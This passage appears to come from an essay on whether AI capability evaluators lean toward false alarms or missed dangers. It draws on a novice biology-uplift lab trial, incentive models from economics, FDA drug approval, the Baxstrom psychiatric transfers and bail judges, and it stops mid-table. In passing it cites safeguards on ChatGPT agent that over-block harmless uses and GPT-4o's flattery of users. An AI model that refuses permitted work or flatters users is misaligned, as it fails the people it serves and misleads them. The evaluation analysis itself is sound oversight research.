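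The flat quiz scores are reassuring about the product, but they hardly bear on the rating. OpenAI used the quizzes to test the safeguards on a pre-release version of the product. As in the preparedness paradox, the scores could have been flat because the model was harmless or because the safeguards on a dangerous model worked.

### A laboratory trial with the classifiers off

To avoid the paradox, a trial must remove the precautions and compare people who have the model with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked through tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They produced a virus that laboratories commonly use as a tool. The researchers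 randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models, which came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and included Opus 4, ran without safety classifiers.

Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no instruction beyond safety and a short course on using AI. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

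Other results slightly favored the AI group. It did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% in the other group, and on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes values below 1, which would mean that AI made novices less likely to succeed.

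Several findings help to explain the modest effect. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, people in the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

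A critic of the two companies' precautions can point out that experts had expected AI to help much more than the trial found. The researchers planned the trial around success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12% and 27%, so both expected AI to more than double the success rate. The trial's best estimate is well below that, which should lower one's opinion of how much these models helped novices in 2025.

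The trial does not show that AI gave no dangerous help. So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completion. The interval for AI's effect runs from a slightly lower success rate to one more than two and a half times as high. The result can support keeping the precaution for someone who thinks a 1.4-fold increase in the number of amateurs able to make a pathogen would be intolerable, or dropping it for someone who thinks only a threefold increase would matter.

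The trial did not clear Opus 4, even though the upper end of the interval, 2.62, is just under Anthropic's 2.8. Anthropic compared average scores on a written plan, while Hong and colleagues compared success rates in the laboratory. The laboratory result also pools several companies' models and gives no figure for Opus 4 alone.

The trial also measured typical novices who worked fixed hours and could not study at home. The people Anthropic and OpenAI worry about are rare, and might be much more persistent or better at getting help from a model. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an amateur at home would not have, so the trial left out obstacles that AI might or might not help with.

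Even a much larger trial that found no uplift would not show that the companies had misdescribed their evidence, because they made their decisions in May and July 2025, before anyone had these results.

### Can such a verdict be a false alarm?

A purely precautionary classification can't be a false alarm, because the evaluators are claiming only that their evidence doesn't rule out the danger. Anthropic's May 2025 statement about Opus 4 would still be true if someone later proved that the model could never have helped anyone make a weapon.

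Evaluators can easily make a claim that could turn out to be a false alarm, even without giving a probability, because implying that a model may well be dangerous is enough. When OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, the news site Semafor ran the story under the headline *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that the company couldn't say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". His position is sensible, but it assumes that the chance of danger was high enough to worry about.

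A precautionary verdict can also be wrong if the evidence did rule the danger out and the evaluators ignored it. Anthropic has some defence against that charge, because it ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and again for Claude Sonnet 4, which it released alongside Opus 4. Its tests could therefore give either answer. If an evaluator said "we cannot rule it out" about every model, the statement would always be true but uninformative.

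The statement can also go out of date. OpenAI used the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence for GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, and the sentence needs new support each time it is used. Precautions also have drawbacks whether or not the danger is real. OpenAI acknowledged that the biology safeguards on ChatGPT agent would sometimes block harmless uses, because it had tuned them to catch as many dangerous requests as possible.

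Evaluators could make their warnings testable by giving a probability. If they gave each of ten models a 20% chance of being dangerous, and careful testing later showed all ten to be harmless, that would be mild evidence of exaggeration, since it would happen about 11% of the time if the estimates were right. With twenty models, it would happen about 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Successive models from one company are not, so in practice it would take more models to provide the same evidence.

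Naming a test in advance would help sooner. Suppose Anthropic had promised to withdraw the protections if a randomised laboratory trial put the upper end of the interval for uplift below 3. The trial by Hong and colleagues would have met that condition, but it would not have met a limit of 2. Either way, the trial would have given an answer, and critics could have argued about the number before anyone knew which side it favoured. Anthropic said only that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. By 2026 it had made a more definite claim about a newer model, one that could be wrong in a way its claim about Opus 4 could not. *RSP Evaluations*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

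An end date would at least oblige the evaluators to look again. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's system card gave one.

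## How does uneven visibility change what an evaluator reports?

An evaluator who expects one kind of mistake to stay hidden has a reason to lean towards it. She can do so without falsifying anything, because most verdicts on AI models leave room for judgment, and she can decide doubtful cases by the likely consequences for herself. False alarms about withheld models seldom come to light, which gives evaluators a reason to warn too often. Whether they do also depends on how often missed dangers come to light and on the drawbacks of raising any alarm, even a correct one.

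### When is it worth raising an alarm?

Suppose an evaluator has tested an AI model and believes it has probability p of being dangerous. If she clears a dangerous model, the mistake becomes known with probability v_M, and she then loses L_M, perhaps in reputation or future work. If she raises a false alarm, the mistake becomes known with probability v_F, and she then loses L_F. She also loses k whenever she raises an alarm, true or false, because the developer may be angry or stop giving her access.

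Clearing the model therefore costs her p·v_M·L_M on average. Raising the alarm costs k for certain, plus (1 − p)·v_F·L_F for the chance that the model is harmless and somebody finds out. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p > (v_F·L_F + k) / (v_F·L_F + v_M·L_M)

The right-hand side is her threshold, the probability of danger above which she warns. Let L_M be 100 and L_F be 20, so that a discovered missed danger hurts her five times as much as a discovered false alarm.

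| | v_M | v_F | k | Threshold | Her verdict at p = 10% | Her verdict at p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every error comes to light | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16.7% | Clear | Alarm |
| Missed dangers surface more often than false alarms | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.6% | Alarm | Alarm |
| Both errors stay hidden and alarms are costly | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 58.3% | Clear | Clear |

In the middle row, the evaluator warns about a model she thinks is 98% likely to be harmless. In the bottom row, she clears models she thinks are 40% likely to be dangerous, so on average four of every ten such models are missed dangers. False alarms are equally hard to discover in both rows.

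If raising an alarm carried no penalty (k = 0 instead of 1), the threshold in the bottom row would return to 16.7%, because only the ratio between the two visibilities would matter, and here they are equal. But when very few errors become visible, even a small k can decide the verdict. The evaluator's expected penalty for clearing a model she knows to be dangerous is only 2, so if k were above 2 she would never raise an alarm.

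A large enough k also reverses the bias in the middle row. With the same visibilities and k = 10, the threshold is 41%. The two pressures cancel when k = L_M·L_F·(v_M − v_F) / (L_M + L_F), which is about 3.8 here. The evaluator warns too readily when k is below this value and clears too readily when it is above. A reform that only protected evaluators from developers' anger could therefore make a balanced evaluator warn too readily.

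"Too readily" here means more readily than she would if every error came to light. The public may have reason to want a different threshold from the one she would use then, because the harm to everyone else may be very different from the harm to her. In the middle row she acts as if a missed danger were 62.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who fears an engineered pandemic may think the true ratio is in the thousands, in which case a threshold of 1.6% is still too high.

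Careful wording can also lower an evaluator's threshold for raising an alarm. As the previous section explained, "we cannot rule the danger out" remains true even if the model turns out to be harmless, so an evaluator who says only that has a v_F of about zero. If she also faces no penalty for raising alarms, her threshold is zero and she will say it about every model. With v_M at 0.25 and k at 1, the threshold is 4%, and only the developer's displeasure keeps her from saying it more often.

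### When only the developer complains

The cost k stands for the developer's reaction, and economists have studied similar reactions in public offices. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, considers officials who decide whether to give applicants something they want, such as a visa or a medical procedure. Superiors cannot check every case, so they rely on complaints. Applicants complain when they are wrongly refused but not when they are wrongly approved. In AI testing, the developer is like the applicant, and a clean verdict is like the visa.

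An official who thinks an applicant should be refused has two options. She can refuse, in which case she is in trouble if she is wrong and the superior follows up the complaint. Or she can approve, in which case there is no complaint and she is in trouble only if the superior happens to check a quiet case and finds the error. If q is the probability that her judgment is right, she refuses honestly only when

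(1 − q) × (share of complaints investigated) ≤ q × (share of quiet approvals investigated)

Suppose the official is right 70% of the time, and the cost of checking rises with the square of how often her superior checks. In this version of the theory, a superior who only wanted to correct errors efficiently would investigate every complaint and 30% of approvals. If the official follows her judgment and refuses, her risk of a penalty is 30% (a 30% chance of being wrong times a 100% chance of being investigated). If she approves against her judgment, it is 21% (70% times 30%), so she approves. Prendergast shows that, with these checking costs, she is better off approving against her judgment at every level of accuracy short of perfection.

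The superior can restore honesty by ignoring some justified complaints and checking more of the cases where no one complains. For an official who is right 70% of the time, the equations give check rates of 89% for complaints and 38% for approvals, which make both of her risks about 27%. Over 1,000 decisions, the superior now carries out about 323 investigations instead of 300, but corrects only 190 errors instead of the 195 that the original checks would have caught if the official had stayed honest anyway.

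Prendergast's theory assumes that only one side complains, which fits commercial AI testing well, because no developer has a reason to protest that an evaluator rated its model too safe. But the theory also assumes that an investigation always finds the truth, so nobody gains by complaining about a correct refusal. That assumption fails for dangerous capabilities, because no investigation can prove that a model lacks one. A developer can therefore dispute a correct alarm almost as easily as a false one. Prendergast points out that if everyone who was refused complained, complaints would carry no information. They would still take up the evaluator's time and reduce goodwill, so they belong in k in the threshold calculation, and they discourage true alarms as much as false ones.

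The theory also needs an outside client. When a company rates its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, no applicant can complain, and k consists of the sales the company gives up.

Complaints can be useful. Prendergast (2002), in *Consumers and Agency Problems*, finds that feedback improves decisions when the people giving it want what the superior wants. This was true of the ChatGPT users who objected to GPT-4o's flattery in 2025, since OpenAI also wanted the fault gone. Problems arise when the complainant's interests diverge from the superior's. One suggestive case comes from outside AI. According to Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective*, narcotics arrests in Los Angeles fell by half between 1998 and 2001, after the police department began to investigate every complaint against its officers.

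### Hiding weak judgment

An evaluator may also lean one way because she doubts her own skill. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models regulators who want both to make good decisions and to seem able to outsiders, such as future employers. Each regulator knows her own ability, but the outsiders do not. She must be either tough or generous towards a company, for example by cutting an electricity supplier's permitted prices or leaving them unchanged. The company knows which decision was right, and it publicises her mistakes only when she has been tough.

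Suppose able regulators are right 90% of the time and weak ones 60%, the two are equally common, and a tough decision is right in half of all cases. If every regulator follows her evidence, outsiders who see a tough decision proved right raise their estimate of the chance that the regulator is able from 50% to 60%. If it is proved wrong, they lower their estimate to 20%. They learn nothing from a generous decision, so their estimate stays at 50%.

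A weak regulator who is tough can therefore expect an estimate of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, which is worse than the 50% she gets by being generous. An able regulator expects 56% from being tough, so she has no reason to avoid it. The weak regulator also gets some satisfaction from being right. With these numbers, she starts to prefer the generous decision against her evidence only if being thought certainly able rather than certainly weak is worth more to her than about 3.3 times that satisfaction.

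Weak regulators cannot all be generous all the time, because outsiders would then take any tough decision as proof of ability, and the weak would start being tough to get the credit. Leaver shows that they end up following their evidence on some occasions and being generous regardless of it on others. She also tested the idea on American state commissions and found that those whose members serve longer terms, and so have less reason to worry about their next job, opened more reviews of electricity prices when costs were falling.

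By the same reasoning, a regulator will be too tough if outsiders can check only her generous decisions. Reputation creates no bias if they can check both kinds of decision, because a weak regulator then can't hide her mistakes by favoring one kind. It also creates no bias if they can check neither, because her choice then reveals nothing about her skill.

An alarm about an AI model is tough on its developer, and a clearance is lenient. Releasing a model tests the clearance, while withholding it keeps the alarm from being tested, so on this theory the weaker evaluators should raise too many alarms. In Leaver's theory, however, the company decides what outsiders learn, and a company that wants lenient treatment exposes mistakes that were too tough. AI developers would like to do the same, but under the theory they need proof. Anthropic could offer something like proof in the dispute over Fable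 5, because the government's alarm concerned particular flaws that other models could also find. Developers seldom have such proof, because a false alarm is much harder to refute than a mistaken clearance.

That makes a bias towards alarm more plausible for models that many people can examine after evaluators clear them. This reasoning does not hold where the developer controls what outsiders learn about both clearances and alarms, for instance through a contract that lets it approve publication. The theory also assumes that evaluators know how good they are and that someone tracks whether their verdicts prove right. Few people outside the field could name the evaluators who cleared a given model, so concern for reputation may influence them less than it influences a utility regulator covered in the local news.

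Leaver's regulators also care about being right when nobody will find out, which the threshold calculation left out. Suppose that every error, whether or not it comes to light, causes the evaluator private regret equal to a tenth of the error's full penalty. Her threshold in the middle row of the table then rises from 1.6% to 6.4%. That is still well below 16.7%, but even this fairly modest regret makes her much less ready to warn about models that are almost certainly harmless.

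### Telling the audience what it expects

Suppose instead that the audience judges an evaluator by how believable her report is. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro built a theory of this kind in 2006 to explain why newspapers slant the news. A reader who cannot check a story trusts the paper more if the story agrees with what he already thinks, because he assumes that both he and good papers are usually right. A paper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains that the paper has a stronger reason to be honest when the truth is more likely to come out afterwards.

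The same can happen in AI testing. Say the public thinks a new model is 60% likely to be dangerous. Half of all evaluators are experts who are always right, and the rest are right 70% of the time. An ordinary evaluator's tests suggest that the model is safe. She accepts the public's 60% as her starting point, so she now thinks the model is 61% likely to be safe.

The public expects experts to say "dangerous" 60% of the time and ordinary evaluators to say it 54% of the time. If an evaluator says "dangerous", the public's estimate of the chance that she is an expert rises to 53%, and if she says "safe" it falls to 47%. If the truth will never come out, an evaluator whose tests indicate "safe" therefore gains by saying "dangerous". If the truth is certain to come out, being wrong exposes her as ordinary, and she can expect an estimate of 36% by saying "safe" and 23% by saying "dangerous". She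 reports honestly once the truth has a better than 32% chance of coming out, provided that the chance is the same whatever she says.

For AI models, the truth is not equally likely to emerge after each verdict, since an alarm can stop the release that would test it. If the truth emerges only after a "safe" verdict, she gets 53% for saying "dangerous" and at best 47% for saying "safe", and any chance of exposure makes the honest answer look worse. Feedback that would keep her honest if it covered both verdicts therefore encourages dishonesty when it covers only "safe" ones.

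If the public instead thinks the model is 60% likely to be safe while the evaluator's tests point to danger, she is tempted to say "safe". This time one-sided feedback restrains her, because "safe" is the verdict that release can prove wrong. With these numbers, she warns if the truth has more than about a 21% chance of coming out after a clearance. She would therefore warn at the 25% in the threshold table but not at the 2% in the bottom row.

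As in Leaver's theory, the audience would eventually notice and discount the popular answer, so the slant would be partial. The most important assumption is that the audience cannot assess the tests and judges the evaluator by whether her conclusion sounds right. That is plausible for most newspaper readers and many politicians, but less so for security researchers who can study the transcripts of a model's attempts. Evaluators also have several audiences with different expectations, and we cannot tell from the theory which one they most want to impress. An evaluator whose funders are worried about AI and one whose clients are developers could run the same tests and slant the results in opposite directions.

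Gentzkow and Shapiro find that the slant shrinks when readers get independent evidence and when separately owned outlets compete. In some recent cases, several organisations have tested the same AI model. For example, OpenAI, AISI and Irregular all examined GPT-6 Astra. This should help, as long as each can publish conclusions the others dislike.

### Is it worth testing carefully?

The theories so far concern what an evaluator says about evidence she already has. Hidden errors also affect how hard she works to get good evidence, and this can be a problem even if her reports are honest.

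With the costs in the threshold table, suppose the evaluator thinks a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. She can decide on that basis or run a perfect test first. If every error comes to light, her best choice without the test is to raise the alarm, which costs her 0.8 × 20 = 16 on average. The perfect test would remove that cost, so it is worth up to 16 to her.

In the middle row, where false alarms rarely surface, she loses an average of only 0.32 by raising the alarm without the test, so the test is worth 0.32 to her. In the bottom row, she would clear the model without the test and lose an average of 0.4. With the test, she would raise the alarm only for a dangerous model and lose an average of 0.2, so the test is worth 0.2. If running the test took effort equivalent to a loss of 1, she would run it only when every error came to light.

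So hidden errors make accuracy less valuable to the evaluator, whether she tends to warn or to clear. The alarmist in the middle row hardly needs to test, because a warning does her little harm whether or not it is right. The evaluator in the bottom row could clear everything and rarely be found wrong. Someone who looked only at how often each one warned would see opposite faults, though both would have the same reason to skimp on testing.

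Milbourn, Shockley and Thakor (2001), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Investments in Information*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about effort. In their model, a manager decides how much to learn about a project before investing in it. Nobody knows how able he is, and the market judges him by how his projects turn out. When the market can see results only for the projects he accepts, he chooses projects efficiently but spends too much on evaluating them. This is probably because extra checking helps him avoid bad projects that would hurt his reputation, while the market never sees how the rejected ones would have turned out.

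Unlike the evaluator in the table, their manager earns credit for success, and his ability determines how likely he is to have a good project available. An outside AI evaluator does not create the models she tests, and people rarely praise her when a released model does no harm. The manager is more like a developer, which builds its own models, decides which to release, and gets most of its reputation from those that reach the public. To avoid an embarrassing failure, a developer might therefore test a model more thoroughly than the risk alone would justify if it hopes to sell it. Under the theory, it has no similar reason to retest a model it has decided to shelve.

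Penalties can also encourage effort while discouraging honesty. Prendergast's officials work harder because they fear being caught in a mistake, but the same fear tempts them to approve people they should refuse. If a superior abolishes the penalties, officials report honestly but have no reason to gather good information. In one case Prendergast works through, an official who makes no effort is only guessing, and effort is almost no burden. Even then, the superior does better without penalties unless effort would make the official right more than 53% of the time.

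An AI institute that shielded its staff from all consequences would face the same problem if they worked only to avoid blame. People who chose a career in testing dangerous technology probably have better motives than that. But even a conscientious evaluator has to choose which tests to spend her limited time on, and it is easy to give low priority to preventing an error that nobody will ever discover.

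More time can ease the conflict. An official who is surer of her judgment fears complaints less, so Prendergast finds that an organisation may do best to let her gather information for longer than the case requires. Outside evaluators of AI models often don't have that time. Some had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described earlier, and an evaluator who is still unsure when the time runs out has more to fear from a dispute with the developer.

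### Learning from half the results

An evaluator who has plenty of energy and no fear of blame can still go wrong because she has learned the wrong lesson from experience. In 1978 the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth examined why experts keep trusting their own judgment in fields where studies have found it to have little or no predictive value. They proposed that people's confidence depends on how often they receive good and bad feedback and how important that feedback is. If most of the feedback is good, people can become confident without being accurate.

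An evaluator who decided by tossing a coin would, on average, clear 50 of the 100 models in the earlier example, including 10 of the 20 dangerous ones. If a quarter of missed dangers came to light, she would hear of only two or three mistakes, and about 95% of her clearances would appear to have been right. Over ten clearances, she would have a 60% chance of having no known mistakes, compared with 88% for the careful evaluator in the same example. Ten clearances without a known mistake are therefore poor evidence that an evaluator can tell dangerous models from safe ones, though they may feel like good evidence to her.

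Learning badly differs from biased reporting, although an outsider may not see the difference. An evaluator responding to her incentives may privately think a model is 3% likely to be dangerous and warn about it anyway. One who has learned badly may sincerely believe the figure is 60%. If neither could be blamed for her report, only the first would change it.

Raising the stakes may not help the second one either. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, review experiments in which larger payoffs did not necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence. They also question whether people will turn to experts for important enough decisions, because this assumes that people know what they do not know. An evaluator who has seen 95% of her clearances work out has no obvious reason to ask for a second opinion.

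The psychological evidence is mixed. In an experiment reported in *Constructivist Coding*, people who learned from selective and biased feedback performed no worse than they would have otherwise. They used their general knowledge of the task to reconstruct their experience rather than simply recording the outcomes they saw, which seems to have protected them from the gaps in the feedback. This is a good reason not to assume that one-sided feedback always harms judgment.

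The result is less reassuring for AI testing, because the experiment used a simple decision task that participants evidently knew well enough to fill the gaps. An evaluator who tries to imagine what a withheld model would have done if released has to rely on her own view of how dangerous it was, which is the view she needs to check. Suppose the coin-tosser assumes that all 50 of her alarms were justified. She would add them to the clearances that seemed to work out and conclude that she had been right about 97 or 98 times in 100, when the true figure was 50.

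## Do drug regulators and judges, who face the same problem, err toward caution?

Drug regulators, psychiatrists and bail judges also get one-sided feedback. When they refuse to approve a drug or free a prisoner, usually no one can find out whether the refusal was right. Researchers have still counted some of the wrong refusals. In one New York case, psychiatrists had plainly been too cautious. Drug regulators seem too strict about some diseases and too lenient about others. Studies of bail decisions have found many mistakes but have not settled whether judges lean towards jail.

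### The drug that nobody got

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Approving a harmful drug resembles a missed danger, while refusing or delaying a good one resembles a false alarm. Patients whom the good drug would have helped seldom know about the mistake.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay by critics of the agency, illustrates the difference with an imaginary child. If a new drug makes him gravely ill, reporters film him in hospital and the careers of the officials who approved it may suffer, but if he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents probably never hear of the drug. The essay also quotes Henry Miller, whose FDA team reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s and was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average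 review took more than two and a half years. Miller says his supervisor found the evidence compelling but refused to sign, because if anything went wrong, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

The supervisor was apparently weighing the blame he might get, as in the previous section's threshold calculation, but this account is one critic's memory of one decision.

Much of the popular writing on this subject comes from opponents of regulation. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market organisation FEE, the economist Alex Tabarrok says that the victims of delayed approval lie in an "invisible graveyard". He argues that wrong approvals get corrected because researchers keep studying drugs after approval, but wrong refusals almost never do.

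Wrong approvals can be harder to see than this suggests. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial in patients with colon polyps found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) cites a disputed estimate by an FDA epidemiologist that Vioxx had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one could not tell whether Vioxx had caused it, and most of the victims were as anonymous as those in Tabarrok's graveyard. Researchers found the harm by comparing people who took the drug with similar people who did not.

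### A second country

In the 1970s the physician William Wardell compared when new drugs became available in different countries, and critics of the FDA began to speak of an American "drug lag". Their main example was beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. Wardell estimated that the delay in introducing one of them, alprenolol, had caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year.

Once doctors in another country prescribe a drug, people can see what it does even if the FDA has not approved it, because the drug is the same chemical in both countries. The length of the delay is then on record, but the number of deaths from it has to be estimated, since it depends on how many Americans would have taken the drug and how much it would have helped them. Carpenter and Ting call Wardell's claim plausible, but they say he did not use a rigorous statistical method, and they know of no attempt to replicate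 his result. Hilts later estimated fewer deaths and blamed the FDA less, but Carpenter and Ting found his evidence thin too.

Comparing countries can also show that a regulator was right not to approve a drug. The FDA had not approved thalidomide when it caused severe birth defects in Europe around 1960. A list of only the good drugs that reached Americans late makes the agency look too cautious, because the list leaves out the harmful drugs the agency kept off the US market.

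Carpenter and Ting considered counting the drugs that the FDA had rejected but other countries had used successfully. There were too few to analyse, because the FDA eventually approves most drugs that are sold abroad. That weakens Tabarrok's claim that wrong refusals almost never get corrected. Many wrong refusals are long delays, which can still kill people.

If every country wrongly refuses the same drug, comparing countries won't reveal the mistake. Other good drugs may never reach a regulator. Carpenter and Ting had reliable records for 16,723 compounds that had reached human testing. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of these to the FDA, and the rest had been abandoned or were in limbo. Most of the rest probably deserved to be dropped, but a company might also drop a good drug because it expects a refusal.

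### Errors without timidity

A regulator who does not fear blame can still refuse good drugs. In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm owns a drug that is either promising or mediocre. The firm knows which, but the regulator knows only the odds. The firm can run up to two trials with public results, and it can apply for approval or give up after either one. A promising drug meets the regulator's standard after one successful trial, while a mediocre one needs two.

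When a firm applies after a single success, the regulator can't tell whether its drug is promising or mediocre. If she approved all such applications, firms with mediocre drugs would apply early too. If she refused them all, she would turn away promising drugs. When promising drugs are fairly rare, one stable outcome is that she refuses just enough early applications to discourage some firms with mediocre drugs from applying early. She therefore approves some mediocre drugs and refuses some promising ones, although she cares only about the quality of the drugs.

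The cost of testing affects which firms the regulator's mistakes help or hurt. Another trial is a heavier expense for a small firm, so the regulator has more reason to suspect that a small firm applied early to avoid paying for one. After short testing, small firms therefore get more of the wrong refusals and big firms get more of the wrong approvals. After long testing the pattern reverses, because a small firm that kept paying for trials probably believes in its drug, and the regulator trusts it more.

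Carpenter and Ting could test only the predictions about wrong approvals, because they had no usable sample of wrong refusals. They looked for two main signs of a wrong approval: a serious change to the drug's warning label, and its withdrawal from the market in another wealthy country. Of 1,071 drugs the FDA had approved since 1984, 6.1% were later withdrawn from at least one such market. Among large firms whose drugs had gone through long testing, the larger ones had fewer wrong approvals by both measures, as the model predicted. The evidence for the short-testing prediction was weaker, and was statistically significant only in a group of 18 drugs.

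The FDA also faces pressure to approve drugs quickly. In the 1990s patients with HIV and other deadly illnesses campaigned for faster reviews, and new rules let companies use less conclusive evidence that a drug worked. A 1992 law made companies pay a fee with each application so that the FDA could hire more examiners. In return, the agency promised that by 1997 it would review 90% of ordinary new drugs within 12 months and 90% of urgent ones within six. The FDA estimated that a company might earn $10 million for each extra month a drug was on sale, which gave the industry a reason to complain about delays. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* concedes that officials came under pressure when AIDS patients organised. Those patients knew which drugs they were waiting for and knew one another, which made the victims of delay visible.

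Approval times fell after 1992. Carpenter and Ting found that faster reviews were associated with fewer wrong approvals, though the result was significant by only one of two measures, and better hazard detection might explain it. This gives some reason to think the FDA could review drugs faster without approving more bad ones, but the study does not show how many good drugs the agency still rejects.

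### One threshold for every disease

Another way to look for excess caution is to calculate how strict the FDA ought to be. The usual threshold for a clinical trial gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses US data on deaths and disability to estimate the harm from rejecting a drug that works and from approving one that doesn't, and looks for the threshold with the lowest expected harm for each disease.

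For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, they put the threshold at 27.9%. About 279 of 1,000 useless drugs would pass at that threshold, compared with 25 under the usual rule. The threshold is so high because a dying patient loses much less by taking a useless drug than by missing one that works. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, they found the usual rule too lenient. Tabarrok, writing about a 2015 version by Montazerhodjat and Lo that covered 25 of the most lethal diseases, gives the prostate cancer threshold as 1.2%. About 12 of the 1,000 useless drugs would pass at that level.

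The researchers in this study did not identify any good drug that the FDA had wrongly refused. Their thresholds depend on how heavily they weighted each error, so someone who weighted a false hope or a wasted month differently would get different thresholds. Tabarrok thinks they underestimated the harm of strictness, because expensive trials also discourage companies from developing new drugs.

Fear of blame alone does not explain these results. An agency that feared only the visible error should be too strict about every disease, but the standard is too loose for prostate cancer. Using one standard for very different diseases would produce both mistakes without any fear. The FDA also does not apply the standard rigidly. UCLA Anderson Review describes how the agency uses its discretion to let seriously ill people who have run out of options try drugs that are more likely to fail. The gap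 between 2.5% and 27.9% therefore probably overstates how strict the FDA is with drugs for dying patients.

### The Baxstrom transfers

In 1961 Johnnie Baxstrom finished a prison sentence for assault in New York. The state had moved him to Dannemora, a secure hospital run by the prison service, and kept him there because its psychiatrists thought he was too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In February 1966 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that New York had denied him equal protection, partly because it had committed him without the jury review available to everyone else facing civil commitment.

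The court ruled on procedure and did not consider whether the psychiatrists' predictions were accurate. The ruling was very useful to researchers because New York moved the patients without picking out those who seemed safest. Within a month, the state began transferring 967 patients from its two secure hospitals to 18 ordinary ones. According to Rappeport's *A Response to "Implications from the Baxstrom Experience"*, the ordinary hospitals prepared for violence by setting up secure wards and offering their staff judo lessons.

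Most of the expected violence did not occur. Steadman's *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience* (1973) reports on a sample of 246 of the patients, followed for about four years. One in five had some record of assault, in hospital or outside. Of the 121 released into the community, 21 were arrested and 9 convicted over an average of two and a half years, mostly for minor offences. Of all 967 patients, only 26 (2.7%) ever returned to a secure hospital.

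About 80% of the patients were false alarms if "dangerous" means committing a recorded assault within four years, and about 97% were if it means needing a secure hospital again. Records miss some assaults, so the true share of violent patients may be higher. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972), an earlier report on the same transfers, puts 27% of the patients in the community after four years, compared with Steadman's one third. In both accounts, about half the patients were in ordinary hospitals and roughly 3% were in prison or a secure hospital.

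Steadman also looked at 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer from the same two hospitals in the preceding two years:

| | Moved because of the ruling | Approved by psychiatrists |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at transfer | 48 (men), 51 (women) | 58 (men), 64 (women) |
| Any recorded assault | 20% | 6% |
| Released into the community | 49% | 36% |
| Arrested after release | 17% | 12% |

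The psychiatrists were not guessing at random. The patients they had passed over were more than three times as likely to have a recorded assault, but they were also about a decade younger, which may explain much of the difference. The psychiatrists' main mistake was to require too little evidence of danger. They detained about four people with no later record of assault for every one who had one.

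Several features of the transfers make the psychiatrists look worse than they were. Half the patients were still in a hospital with staff watching them, so continued precautions may explain some of the calm. Patients had also spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals, and violence declines with age. Rappeport, a court psychiatrist in Baltimore, accepted that the doctors had overrated the danger by 1966, but suggested that their predictions were out of date and might have been more realistic after four years. He also thought that patients would behave well after a long confinement to avoid going back. If so, the detention helped to make them safe. Nobody had released a comparable group early, so the transfers can't show how many of the original predictions were wrong.

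Even knowing the outcomes, Steadman could not find a good way to identify the dangerous patients. Those who returned to secure hospitals were younger (33 on average, compared with 47 for the whole group) and had more serious criminal records. But more than 90% of the patients with the worst records never returned. Serious violence was so rare that any rule strict enough to catch most of it would also have detained many harmless people. Steadman thought the public wanted this caution but doubted that psychiatrists should simply go along with it.

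Baxstrom himself was released in May 1966, after a jury found that he did not need to be in hospital. He died of epileptic seizures weeks later, and Rappeport mentions evidence that he had stopped taking his medication. A count of assaults and arrests does not include deaths like his.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

No court has released every bail defendant for the benefit of researchers, but courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are much stricter than others. Suppose three judges get 100 defendants each:

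| | Released | Released and then missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 70 | 7 |
| Middling judge | 80 | 11 |
| Lenient judge | 90 | 15 |

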